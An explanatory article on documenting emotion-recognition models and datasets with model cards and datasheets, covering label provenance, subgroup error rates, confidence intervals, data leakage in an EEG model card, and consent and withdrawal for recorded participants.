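# Model cards and datasheets for emotion-recognition systems: documenting the model, the data and the people recorded

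## How emotion-recognition systems learn from recorded people

An emotion-recognition system is software that infers a person's emotion from the face, the voice, the body or physiological signals such as heart rate and skin conductance. Developers propose these systems for uses such as health care, education, driver monitoring and marketing. Most current systems learn from datasets instead of following hand-written rules for what an emotion such as anger looks like. These datasets are collections of recordings of people, usually with emotion labels chosen by someone other than the person recorded. Developers can describe this process to outsiders in a datasheet, which covers a dataset, and a model card, which covers a trained model. Following one recording into a model helps show what these documents need to contain.

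### From a face to an output

*AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) describes a training set built from photographs found on the web. The team combined emotion words with words for gender, age or ethnicity to make search phrases such as "furious young lady". Native speakers wrote equivalents in five other languages, and the team sent 1,250 phrases in all to Google, Bing and Yahoo. Software then found the faces and marked 66 points on each. Users of the dataset receive the cropped face, the points and the labels. The crop leaves out the occasion, the other people present and any caption, so nobody can tell from it whether a young woman with drawn brows and an open mouth was furious or was pulling a face for a friend's camera.

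An annotator then looks at the face. The team hired 12 annotators at the University of Denver and gave them eleven options: neutral, happy, sad, surprise, fear, anger, disgust, contempt, none of these, uncertain, and no face. The team had time and money for only one annotator per image, and a second might well have chosen differently. On 36,000 images that two annotators labelled independently, they agreed 60.7% of the time. When one chose fear, the other chose surprise about 15% of the time. The labels often didn't match the search phrases either. Annotators saw anger in only 12.2% of the images that anger phrases had returned, and happiness in 29.5% of the same images.

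The label file doesn't record these disagreements. Mollahosseini and colleagues reserved the doubly labelled images for testing, where each image needed a single category. If the annotators disagreed and one of them had picked the emotion in the search phrase, the team used that emotion, which settled 29.5% of the disagreements. For the rest, the team chose one of the two labels at random. About 28 in every 100 images in that test set therefore have a randomly chosen label, and a user can't tell from the file which ones they are.

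Training comes next. Hu, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *OpenFace 3.0*, used AffectNet to train the emotion module of a free facial-analysis toolkit. For each image the model computes a probability for each of eight emotions, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that these probabilities move towards a target built from the stored label. For emotion $i$ and stored label $y$, the target is

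$$\tilde{y}_i = (1-\alpha)\,\delta_{i,y} + \frac{\alpha}{8}$$

where $\delta_{i,y}$ is 1 for the labelled emotion and 0 for the others, and $\alpha$ is a small number. The labelled emotion thus gets nearly all the weight, and the other seven get an equal sliver each. The slivers look like a record of doubt, but they have nothing to do with the annotators' doubts. AffectNet's annotators often confused fear with surprise and practically never with contempt, yet a face with the label "fear" gives surprise and contempt the same share.

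The finished model assigns each new face one of the eight emotions. On AffectNet images it matched the stored label about 60% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the annotators' similar rate of agreement, because they had eleven options and the model had eight. Anyone can install the toolkit with a single line of code. Hu and colleagues' summary of their training data describes AffectNet in one line, as a million images with eight emotions and valence and arousal scores. Mollahosseini and colleagues report that people had labelled only about 450,000 of the million images, and that some 319,000 of those have one of the eight emotion labels.

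Models that answer in free text need one more step, because their words must be converted into emotion labels before they can be scored. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) tested several vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. The team scored the replies with a dictionary that turned "bored", "confused" and "embarrassed" into neutral, and "smug" into happiness. They printed the dictionary in the paper. Without it, readers would not know that "bored" was counted as neutral.

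### Categories, scores and muscle movements

"Fear" is an emotion category, a word from a fixed list. AffectNet's annotators also gave most faces two numbers between −1 and 1: valence, which is how positive or negative the emotion is, and arousal, which is how excited or calm it is. An angry face might get a valence of −0.6 and an arousal of 0.7. A facial action unit is a code for a movement of the face. Action unit 12 means the corners of the lips are pulled up, and action unit 6 means the cheeks are raised. An annotator who records both has described a smile without labeling an emotion. A separate set of rules then converts the two action units into a sign of happiness.

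Each kind of label needs its own explanation. A valence score can't be interpreted without its scale, and Schneider, Pavlitska and colleagues (2025) found many scales in the 25 datasets they surveyed for *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference*. A valence of 2 is decidedly negative in DEAP, which runs from 1 to 9, and mildly positive in AFEW-VA, which runs from −10 to 10. Category labels can mislead because the same label can be produced in different ways. For 900,000 images in EmotioNet, software detected the action units and a rule converted them into an emotion, so units 1, 2, 12 and 25 together became "happily surprised". In AffectNet, the same label would rest on a person's impression of a face.

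### Perceived and felt emotion

Dataset creators also do not always say which sense of emotion their labels record. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) distinguishes the emotion a speaker feels, the emotion a listener perceives, and the emotion the speaker is trying to convey. AffectNet's annotators could only supply perceived emotion. To find out what a person felt, researchers usually ask them, but the person may conceal the emotion, misremember it or struggle to name it. Actors provide the clearest cases of intended emotion. In the CREMA-D dataset, 91 actors speak 12 set sentences in six emotions. Listeners who heard only the audio recognised the intended emotion 40.9% of the time, according to *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*.

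For *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations*, Park, Cha and colleagues (2020) recorded 32 people in paired ten-minute debates about Yemeni refugees in South Korea. Each participant then watched the video and rated their own emotions and their partner's for every five seconds, and five outsiders rated everyone. Agreement between the self, partner and outsider ratings was generally low. For 22 of the 32 participants, the outsiders' arousal ratings were closer to the person's own than the debate partner's were. This may not mean that strangers read people better, since the outsiders' ratings were a majority vote of five and the partner's were one person's. The self-ratings also have a weakness, because participants gave them while looking at their own faces on a screen, much as an observer would.

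The difference matters a great deal to a model. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech and tested them on MuSE, a dataset of unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated themselves straight afterwards. The measure was the concordance correlation coefficient,

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}$$

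where $x$ and $y$ are the predictions and the ratings, $\rho$ is their correlation, and $\sigma$ and $\mu$ are their standard deviations and means. It is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for no agreement, and it penalises predictions that rise and fall correctly but sit too high or too low. On arousal, the audio model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. On valence it went from 0.42 to 0.26. The trouble starts before the model, because the human observers' arousal ratings did not agree with the speakers' either (−0.04).

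There are exceptions. On IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted conversations, the arousal score fell only from 0.61 to 0.53. Its actors had rated themselves after re-watching their recordings, which probably brought their ratings closer to an observer's. And when MuSE speakers talked about something of great personal significance, the best model reached 0.8 on valence. That result is promising but tentative, because the same language model had also graded the significance, and the team reviewed only a tenth of the grades by hand.

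Written language shows a similar gap. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports agreement of about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha between participants and outside annotators in customer-service chats, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Annotators often chose gratitude where participants reported relief. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that human annotators did better when they were demographically similar to the writer, which is one reason to record who the annotators were.

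Even specialists can be wrong about whether a dataset's emotion labels come from outside annotators or from the people recorded. Schneider and colleagues count 13 datasets labeled only by outside annotators and six that also include self-reports. They put IEMOCAP in the first group, although El-Tawil and colleagues found speakers' own ratings for 2,411 of its 10,039 segments.

### Laboratory and web-collected datasets

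Researchers have to meet people to ask them what they felt, and in a laboratory they do. They can also document who took part. Park and colleagues report that all their participants were students at one Korean university, aged 19 to 36, that everyone gave written consent, and that 21 of the 32 also agreed to the release of their video. But laboratory datasets are narrow. DISFA, which Hu and colleagues used to train OpenFace on action units, shows 27 people watching a four-minute video.

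A dataset collected from the web has far more faces, lighting conditions and camera angles than one recorded with participants, but researchers cannot question the people in it. For AffectNet, Mollahosseini and colleagues had to estimate even age and gender, by running Microsoft's face-analysis software on 50,000 of the images. The software classed 49% of the faces as men and put the average age at 33.

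A system's performance depends on the data it learned from. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues tested two versions of one neural network, DAN. On CREMA-D, the version trained on AffectNet identified 48.7% of the emotions, and the version trained on RAF-DB identified 39.7%. The test data matter even more. FaceReader 10, a commercial product, scored 98.7% on ADFES, a set of still images of actors at the peak of an expression, but 14.9% on CREMA-D, about what random guessing would give. A buyer who knew only the ADFES score would have badly misjudged the product. CREMA-D's actors also performed under controlled conditions, so laboratory conditions alone don't explain the gap, but they were speaking, and at several levels of intensity.

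Details that a laboratory collects carefully can also be lost when a dataset is copied. For the *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*, Cao, Cooper and colleagues (2017) had 2,443 people rate 90 clips each, which gave 95% of the clips more than seven ratings. In the copy that TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, distributes, each record contains only the sound, one of six labels and a speaker number. This copy omits the spread of the ratings and the actor's face, age and ethnicity.

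### The case for documentation in 2018

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), circulated as a draft in March 2018, described this problem in machine learning generally. Anyone could download standard datasets and trained models, and large companies were building tools for people with little expertise. Many datasets came with little or no explanation of how their creators had gathered them or what they were good for. The same was true of most commercial services that ran a model on data sent in by a customer's program. The draft cited services that guessed gender from faces, whose customers had no document warning them that the services were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on as many as 33% of darker-skinned women.

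The draft borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics. A capacitor comes with a datasheet that gives its operating temperatures, its tolerance and a graph of how its capacitance changes over 1,000 hours. An engineer can use the part without knowing how the factory made it, because the datasheet states the conditions under which the figures hold. FaceReader's 98.7% figure badly needs its conditions stated too. The analogy is weaker for measurement, because capacitance has an agreed unit and instruments to measure it, whereas two trained annotators labelling the same face for AffectNet disagreed four times in ten. The documentation for an emotion dataset therefore has to explain how its creators arrived at the labels as well as when the results hold.

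The March draft covered models as well as datasets. Later that year, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a separate document for models. A model card states in one or two pages what a trained model is for and how well it performs, with separate results for different groups of people and conditions. One of the paper's two sample cards describes a smile detector. The cards are meant for developers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model, who might use a card to seek a remedy.

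A datasheet answers a set list of questions about a dataset, from why its creators made it to who maintains it. Its main readers are the creators and people choosing a dataset. In the later version of their paper, Gebru and colleagues ask creators to read most of the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. The researchers also hope datasheets will reach journalists, policymakers and the people whose data is included.

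Both ideas spread. Each paper had more than 2,000 citations by late 2025, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, had adopted model cards. Documentation has since become partly automated. *CroissantMiner* (2026), which presents a tool that extracts dataset descriptions automatically, reports that over 700,000 datasets have machine-readable descriptions in a format called Croissant. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires this format for dataset submissions. Gebru and colleagues had argued against automating datasheets because they thought creators should have to think about the answers.

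## What a model card discloses

Mitchell and colleagues divide a model card into nine parts: the model's details, its intended use, the factors that may affect its performance, the metrics, the data used to evaluate it, the data used to train it, the results (under the heading "quantitative analyses"), ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They expect developers to adapt the list to their own model. Some software now comes with a blank template. The one in mlr3fairness, an add-on for the programming language R, has the same nine headings and most of the original prompts.

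### The descriptive parts

The model details identify the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and an address for questions. Mitchell and colleagues want the developer's name partly so that readers can spot conflicts of interest. The version number matters because results for one version can mislead a user of another. Mitchell and colleagues' second sample card compares versions 1 and 5 of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "lesbian" and "gay", while version 5 treated such terms much more evenly. For an emotion-recognition model, this part should also state whether the output is a list of categories or scores for valence and arousal, and give the scales for any scores.

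The developer lists the model's intended purposes and users under intended use, along with uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea for the out-of-scope list from warning labels on food and toys. For an emotion model, this section should state which sense of emotion the model predicts. A model trained on AffectNet estimates how an annotator would label a face, so saying that it "detects emotions" overstates what it does. The out-of-scope list could also include use on people who are talking, since FaceReader did far worse on speaking actors than on still images.

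The ethical considerations section covers sensitive data, effects on health or safety, steps taken to reduce risks, and especially fraught uses. Developers should try to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. If they can't, Mitchell and colleagues ask them to state that they considered the risk and that it remains unknown. For an emotion model, the people most obviously at risk are job applicants, pupils and patients, and some uses involving these groups now carry legal duties. The caveats section covers remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data or further tests that the results suggest are needed.

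### Factors: groups, instruments and environment

A factor is anything that might make the model perform better or worse. Mitchell and colleagues sort factors into three kinds: groups of people, the instruments that capture the input, and the environment.

For models that work on images of people, Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping people by age, gender and skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, all judged by appearance. Obtaining these attributes is a separate problem, and they advise developers to consult privacy and legal experts before inferring them.

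"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends reporting results for combinations of attributes as well as for each attribute alone, and uses a court case to explain why. In 1976, Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost a lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. Similarly, an emotion model can have acceptable results for women overall and for older people overall, but poor results for older women.

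Instruments include the camera, its lens and its software, such as image stabilisation or the background blur in portrait mode. For speech the equivalent is the microphone, and for brain signals it is the number and position of the electrodes. The environment includes factors like lighting and humidity. An emotion model's card also needs a few details that a face detector's card could omit, such as whether the person is speaking and whether they are acting.

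The developer lists everything that could plausibly affect performance under "relevant factors" and only what they tested under "evaluation factors", and should explain any difference between the two lists. A short second list may reflect missing data rather than carelessness, since a developer can't report results by skin type if no test set records it. A buyer can still compare the lists to see which factors haven't been tested.

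Mitchell and colleagues leave details about the annotators to the dataset's documentation, including who they were, what instructions and pay they received, and how often they agreed. That is reasonable for a model that recognises plants, but an emotion model often learns to predict the annotators' judgement itself, so a model card without a datasheet omits much of the information needed to understand the model.

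### Evaluation data and training data

A model card should describe the test data in more detail than the training data. The developer should name the test datasets, explain why they were chosen and describe any preprocessing, such as cropping faces. Mitchell and colleagues want at least some of these datasets to be publicly available so that others can check the results. They also want the datasets to include difficult cases. For a model intended for a workplace where most people look alike, they suggest one test set that resembles the staff and another with people on whom the model may perform worse, such as children and the elderly.

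Ideally the card would describe the training data as fully as the evaluation data. But the training data may be proprietary or covered by a confidentiality agreement, and then Mitchell and colleagues ask only for basic details, chiefly how the data are distributed across groups. Their toxicity card does roughly this. It describes the training data as proprietary, then gives the kinds of forum the comments came from and the labellers' definition of "toxic". The mlr3fairness template has three prompts under evaluation data and none under training data.

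This compromise is defensible, because companies might refuse to publish cards at all if they had to reveal their data, and a good test shows how a model performs regardless of what it was trained on. But a test only covers the conditions in the test set. The choice of training set also affects how a model does on unfamiliar data, as it did for DAN on CREMA-D, so knowing the training set gives a reader some basis for guessing how a model will behave elsewhere. The minimum is also poorly suited to emotion models, because a table with the number of women and men in the training data doesn't show whether the labels came from actors' scripts, annotators or software. A company could disclose that in a sentence without releasing any recordings.

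### Metrics and the four error rates

The metrics part lists the measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them and any decision threshold. A smile detector, for instance, computes the probability that a face is smiling, and with a threshold of 0.5 it labels every face above 0.5 as "smiling". A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more missed smiles. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that online cards include a slider that shows the error rates at different thresholds. Many emotion models have no threshold and output the most probable category. The card should state this, because a face with a 30% probability of anger may then get the same label as a face with 95%.

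For models that output a score, such as valence, Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing averages and spread across groups. For models that output a category, they recommend four error rates. Suppose a smile is the "positive" result. A true positive (TP) is a smiling face that the detector labels as smiling, and a false negative (FN) is a smiling face that it misses. A false positive (FP) is an unsmiling face that it labels as smiling, and a true negative (TN) is an unsmiling face that it labels correctly. Then

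$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{false negative rate} = \frac{FN}{FN+TP}$$

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TP} \qquad \text{false omission rate} = \frac{FN}{FN+TN}$$

The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling people the detector labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling people it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong. People easily confuse the first two rates with the last two.

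The difference shows up in an invented example with two groups of 200 faces.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 100 | 40 |
| Unsmiling faces | 100 | 160 |
| True positives | 90 | 36 |
| False negatives | 10 | 4 |
| False positives | 12 | 19 |
| True negatives | 88 | 141 |
| False positive rate | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| False negative rate | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| False discovery rate | 11.8% | 34.5% |
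| False omission rate | 10.2% | 2.8% |

In both groups, the detector misses a tenth of the smiles, wrongly labels about 12% of unsmiling faces as smiling, and is right about 89% of the time. But when it labels someone as smiling, it is wrong 12% of the time in group A and 35% of the time in group B. If the model detected anger instead, with the same results, and a guard stopped everyone it flagged, those same shares of the people stopped would not be angry.

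The cause is the base rate, which is the share of faces that really are smiling: 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Group B has more unsmiling faces to raise false alarms on and fewer smiles to find. Writing FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and $p$ for the base rate,

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{\text{FPR}\,(1-p)}{\text{FPR}\,(1-p) + (1-\text{FNR})\,p}$$

Without $p$, a buyer can't work out what the published results mean for their own setting. Suppose a buyer runs the same detector on 1,000 drivers, of whom only 50 are smiling. It finds 45 of the smiles and wrongly flags 114 of the other 950 drivers, so about 72% of the smiles it reports are wrong, even though the model hasn't changed. Base rates in emotion datasets are also a poor guide to everyday life, because they depend on what the creators searched for or asked actors to perform. A card should therefore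 give the number of positive and negative examples in each group, next to the error rates.

Developers generally cannot make every error rate equal across groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which concerns tools for predicting reoffending, proves that when base rates differ between groups, a tool with equal false discovery rates must have unequal false positive or false negative rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) reaches a similar result for numerical scores, except when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Developers therefore have to choose which errors to equalise, and people will disagree about the choice. Whoever runs a surveillance system may want few false negatives, while the people under surveillance may want few false positives, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. Mitchell and colleagues recommend publishing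 all four rates (false positive, false negative, false discovery and false omission) and explaining which ones the developer prioritised.

### The smile detector

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a model card for a real smile detector. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built the detector in 2018 by retraining a face-recognition neural network on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs. The card lists uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing photos to blind people and finding photos of people smiling. It lists younger audiences as the main target.

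The card also describes the detector as "Not suitable for emotion detection or determining affect", because annotators labelled smiles by physical appearance and not by underlying emotion. A developer could train the same network on the same photographs, label the output "happy", and have an emotion-recognition system with no better evidence about anyone's emotions.

The card lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera type, lens type, lighting and humidity as relevant factors, but reports results only for gender and age. Third-party annotators judged both from the photographs, labelling each person male or female and young or old with example faces as a guide. The card's caveats include the absence of race and skin type and the need to test across a spectrum of genders. The training and test images both come from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that Mitchell and colleagues chose as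 a basic demonstration, so the results don't show how the detector handles people who aren't celebrities.

The card gives all four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, and they range from 0.04 to 0.14. It breaks them down by gender, age and the two combined, with 95% confidence intervals from bootstrap resampling. In a bootstrap, a computer draws thousands of new test sets at random from the original, allowing repeats, and records how much the error rate varies between them.

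The detector's false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for any other group, so when it labels an older man as smiling, it is more often wrong. Its false negative rate is higher for men as a whole, so it also misses more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the detector may be unsuitable for a diverse audience, and that it works best where finding smiles matters more than finding their absence, as in an app that collects "fun moments". Such an app would still suit older men poorly, because more of the faces it collected from them would be unsmiling.

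The high rate for older men has at least two possible causes. The detector may classify their unsmiling faces as smiling more often, or fewer older men in CelebA may be smiling, as in group B above. The card doesn't list how many faces in each group are smiling. A reader could estimate this by solving the formula for $p$, but would have to read the other rates off a chart. Mitchell and colleagues suggest further training on images of older men, which makes sense if the detector makes more errors on their faces but might leave much of the gap in place if fewer of them are smiling.

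### Uncertainty in small groups

An emotion model with eight categories needs these four error rates for each emotion, treating that emotion as positive and the other seven as negative. If the model labels a frightened face "surprise", that counts as a false negative for fear and a false positive for surprise. Two genders, three age bands and six skin types make 36 groups, so a full card would contain 1,152 rates. Even if a developer had 3,600 test faces divided evenly among the groups and emotions, each group would have 100 faces, with only 12 or 13 for each emotion.

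Error rates from so few faces are very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. One such method, the Wilson interval, gives

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the error rate in the test, $n$ is the number of faces behind it and $z$ is 1.96. Here is the result for a detector that always misses exactly one smile in ten:

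| Smiling faces tested | Smiles missed | 95% interval for the false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 40 | 4 | 4.0% to 23.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8% to 40.4% |

Group A is the row with 100 faces, and group B is the row with 40. Their false negative rates are identical in the test, but the true rates could easily differ by ten percentage points. The gap in false discovery rates is better supported, because the intervals, 6.9% to 19.4% and 23.4% to 47.7%, don't overlap. Ten faces are too few to tell an excellent detector from a useless one.

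The interval also depends on the method used to calculate it. The simplest textbook formula, which assumes a large sample, puts the last row between −8.6% and 28.6%, although an error rate can't be negative. The bootstrap can make the result for the group with the least data look the most certain. If a group has five smiling faces and the detector finds them all, every resampled test set also has no misses, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 43%.

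Recent statistical work addresses the problem of comparing a model's performance across small subgroups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) criticises earlier tests for relying only on large-sample approximations and proposes a method for sparse intersectional groups. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for subgroup comparisons, uses a different interval for one common measure when a group has 50 members or fewer. It also ranks subgroups by the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence for it, so readers needn't search through hundreds of results. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts a subgroup's gap only where it exceeds its confidence interval, which stops random noise in tiny groups from looking like discrimination. But a group of ten people will rarely count, however badly the model performs for them, so a card using such a measure still needs to show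 the group sizes.

### DREAMS: a card for an emotion model

*DREAMS* (Khadka, Lind and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that generates model cards for models using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The developer writes the descriptions in a configuration file, and the tool combines them with charts from training and testing. One sample card in the paper's July 2025 revision covers an emotion model that classifies EEG recordings as negative, neutral or positive.

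The model was trained on FACED, a dataset of EEG recordings from 123 people watching 28 video clips. Chen, Wang and colleagues chose the clips to evoke eight emotions or a neutral state (*A Large Finer-grained Affective Computing EEG Dataset*, 2023).

The card covers the technical side well. It gives the training settings, the number of parameters, 95% confidence intervals, and a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the model gave each output for each true category. Readers can use that table to calculate all four error rates for each category. The card also has a short list of limitations, which mentions noisy electrodes and missing data.

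The documentation for Khadka and colleagues' tool omits the intended use, factors and results by group. Omitting the intended use is a serious gap because they promote the tool for medical applications. A doctor considering the model for patients would need to know that the participants in FACED, Chen and colleagues' dataset, were native Chinese, aged 17 to 38, and reported no history of neurological or psychiatric disorders. Results by gender would have been easy to add, since FACED includes a file listing each participant's age and gender.

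The card mentions gender once, under limitations, where it gives a male-to-female ratio of 3:1. But 75 of the 123 participants were women. The card also calls this ratio a "class imbalance", although the classes are negative, neutral and positive. Those classes are imbalanced, with 12 negative clips, 12 positive and only 4 neutral. A model that always predicted "negative" would be right 43% of the time.

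A bigger problem is that the card describes its results as coming from an independent test set, but the example code in DREAMS's *Get Started* guide, which uses the same dataset and network, doesn't have one. By default, TorchEEG, the library that loads the data, cuts the last 30 seconds of each person's recording for each clip into one-second pieces, 103,320 in all. The code then puts a random 80% of the pieces into training and keeps the rest for validation. For a typical person and clip, 24 seconds go into training and 6 into validation, so the model is validated on the same people watching the same clips as in training. The code also uses the validation pieces both to pick the best version of the model and to report its results.

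In *Achieving Reproducibility in EEG-Based Machine Learning*, Kinahan, Saidi and colleagues (2024) assigned random labels to EEG recordings of a person imagining movements. When each recording got its own label, a classifier scored 0.50, as expected by chance. When neighbouring recordings shared a label, it scored 0.88, because EEG signals recorded close together in time resemble one another. The pieces of a FACED clip also share a label, and Chen and colleagues showed clips of the same kind one after another. In their tests, a simpler model distinguished positive from negative emotions with 78.8% accuracy on people it had trained on and 69.3% on new people. For nine categories, accuracy fell from 51.1% to 35.2%.

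The confidence intervals are far too narrow as estimates of how well the model would do on someone new, because the code treats the 20,664 validation pieces as independent when they come from only 123 people. At 80% accuracy, the usual formula would give a margin of about half a percentage point.

Testing on new people still wouldn't show whether a model has learned to recognise emotion. Meta's *Emotion classification* benchmark uses FACED and keeps the people in training and testing separate, but its documentation warns that a model might recognise the video clip instead of the emotion, because everyone watched the same clips. The labels can't rule this out, because TorchEEG takes them from the clip's category. Participants rated their own emotions after every clip, but those ratings aren't used, so someone who was bored by an amusing clip is still labelled positive.

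Kinahan and colleagues propose a card for EEG models that would disclose some of this. It keeps the original framework and adds sections on the experimental protocol, preprocessing, how settings were tuned, and data and code sharing. In one of their experiments, accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.94 when they let the test data influence a step before training that combines the electrode signals. Their sample card, for a hypothetical model, states under preprocessing that the developers selected electrodes using only the training data. An emotion model's card needs a similar line stating whether anyone in the test data also appears in the training data.

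## What a datasheet asks about an emotion dataset

Much of what the DREAMS card left out, such as who took part in FACED and where its labels came from, belongs in a datasheet for that dataset. The developer of any model trained on the data can then cite the datasheet. Gebru and colleagues list 50 questions for a datasheet, in seven groups that roughly follow the dataset lifecycle: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Nine of the questions apply only to datasets about people.

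The team refined the questions for about two years, partly by watching product teams at two large American technology companies try to answer them. They reworded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. After lawyers reviewed the list, the team also replaced questions about legal compliance with questions of fact. Dataset creators therefore have to describe how they asked for consent, and in what words, but don't have to declare that it was valid. A useful answer gives readers the facts they need to judge the dataset, instead of evading the question with the creator's own favourable judgement.

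### Motivation and composition

The motivation questions cover why a dataset exists, who made it and who paid for it. *EmoTale* (Hjuler, Skat-Rørdam and colleagues, 2025) answers them well for a dataset of acted emotional speech in Danish and English. Researchers had almost no Danish recordings for testing speech models, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation paid for the work through a project with a child psychiatry unit, which explains why some of the speakers are children. A general answer such as "to advance research on emotion recognition" would not explain this, because it applies to nearly every emotion dataset.

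A dataset can also have more than one purpose. *WELD* (Sun, 2025) describes 30 months of emotion data from 49 people at a Chinese technology organisation. Ceiling cameras in the office recorded their faces as they worked. The organisation already ran a wellbeing-monitoring programme, and it told staff that the data could be used for internal management as well as anonymised research. A datasheet that listed research as the only purpose would have left out the use that staff had most reason to care about.

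The composition question "what do the instances represent?" needs a careful answer even for a set of faces. The faces in Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues' *EmoNet-Face* (2025) come from image generators, which the team prompted with phrases such as a 70-year-old woman "who seems to experience triumph". Another AI model supplied the labels for the largest part of the dataset, 203,201 images. The team recorded no one, so it had no subjects to ask for consent, although the generators presumably learned from photographs of real people. No one felt the emotions shown either, so the labels can only describe how an expression looks.

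For recordings of real people, the most important composition question is whether someone could identify them. Replacing names with numbers doesn't make a video of a face anonymous. *egoEMOTION* (2025), which presents recordings from 43 people wearing camera glasses, acknowledges that its video is inherently identifiable. *GAViD* (2026), which presents videos of groups collected from YouTube, gives a weaker answer. It reports that the videos were reviewed for private or sensitive information and that names, addresses and contacts were removed. But people's faces are also private information, and removing them would make the dataset useless.

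Even numerical evidence of anonymity can mislead. The released part of WELD has no images, only hourly emotion scores under pseudonyms such as P01. Sun checked its k-anonymity, a measure of how many people share each combination of potentially identifying details, and reports a minimum group size of eight. But the pseudonym is one of those details, so all the records in a group belong to the same employee, and the figure doesn't show that anyone is hidden among seven colleagues. Better evidence comes from a simulated attack, in which someone who knew when an employee had been present did no better than chance at finding that employee's records.

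### Collection and consent

Gebru and colleagues ask about notice, consent and withdrawal in three separate questions, and ask creators to reproduce the exact wording of any notice or consent form. The wording matters because a person may agree to take part in a study without agreeing that strangers can download the video. The statement "All participants gave informed consent" doesn't show whether they agreed to both. *Smile on the Face, Sadness in the Eyes* (2025), which presents face and eye recordings of 121 people watching emotional clips, includes the form in its supplementary material, so readers can check. *PicturePerfect* (2026), which presents performed expressions for face-replacement software, at least states that the signed forms allowed commercial use and the training of AI models.

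People can also consent to some uses of their data and not others. For *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (2025), González-González, Belharbi and colleagues recorded 300 people in Canada talking about things they enjoyed, disliked or kept putting off. Participants chose how researchers could use their videos before recording, and could change their choices afterwards, when they knew what they had said. All 300 agreed to be in the dataset, but 61 refused to let their images appear in publications and seven refused to be part of machine-learning competitions. The team lists the 61 in the files it distributes, so later users can respect their choice. If participants had been asked to accept or refuse all uses together, the team would have had to either leave those people out or publish their images against their wishes.

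*GAViD* addresses consent with a copyright licence. Under "Data Collection and Consent", it reports using only YouTube videos with a Creative Commons licence, which lets others copy and adapt a work. The person who uploaded a video grants that licence, but a guest filmed at a wedding may not even know that the video exists. A datasheet would make this problem easier to spot because it covers licences under distribution and consent under collection.

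Participants in WELD gave signed consent each year. Sun reports that signing was never a condition of employment and that the study excluded new staff during their four-week probation. People may still find it hard to refuse their employer, so the number who declined would help a reader judge how free they felt to do so. Sun also gives a reference number for a university board's decision to exempt the study from full review, but readers can't look it up because it ends in "0XX", apparently an unfilled placeholder.

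### Withdrawing consent

Gebru and colleagues ask whether people who consented can later revoke that consent, entirely or for certain uses. A useful answer explains whom to contact, what the creators will delete and how soon, and what happens to copies. *PicturePerfect* promises an email address on the download page through which participants can request removal at any time. This gives participants a clear way to ask, but deleting a video from the creators' server doesn't remove copies held by others.

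Sun's withdrawal procedure goes further. When someone withdraws, the team deletes their more sensitive data from its active systems. Within 30 days, it also sends the person's pseudonym to everyone with approved access, who may not use that person's data in further analysis. The same applies to people who have left the organisation. But the paper describes the hourly data in one place as publicly available on Zenodo, a research repository, and in another as available only under a written agreement. If the data is public, the team can't reliably notify everyone who downloaded it, as it can with people who signed an agreement. A full answer would also state whether withdrawal affects models already trained on the data.

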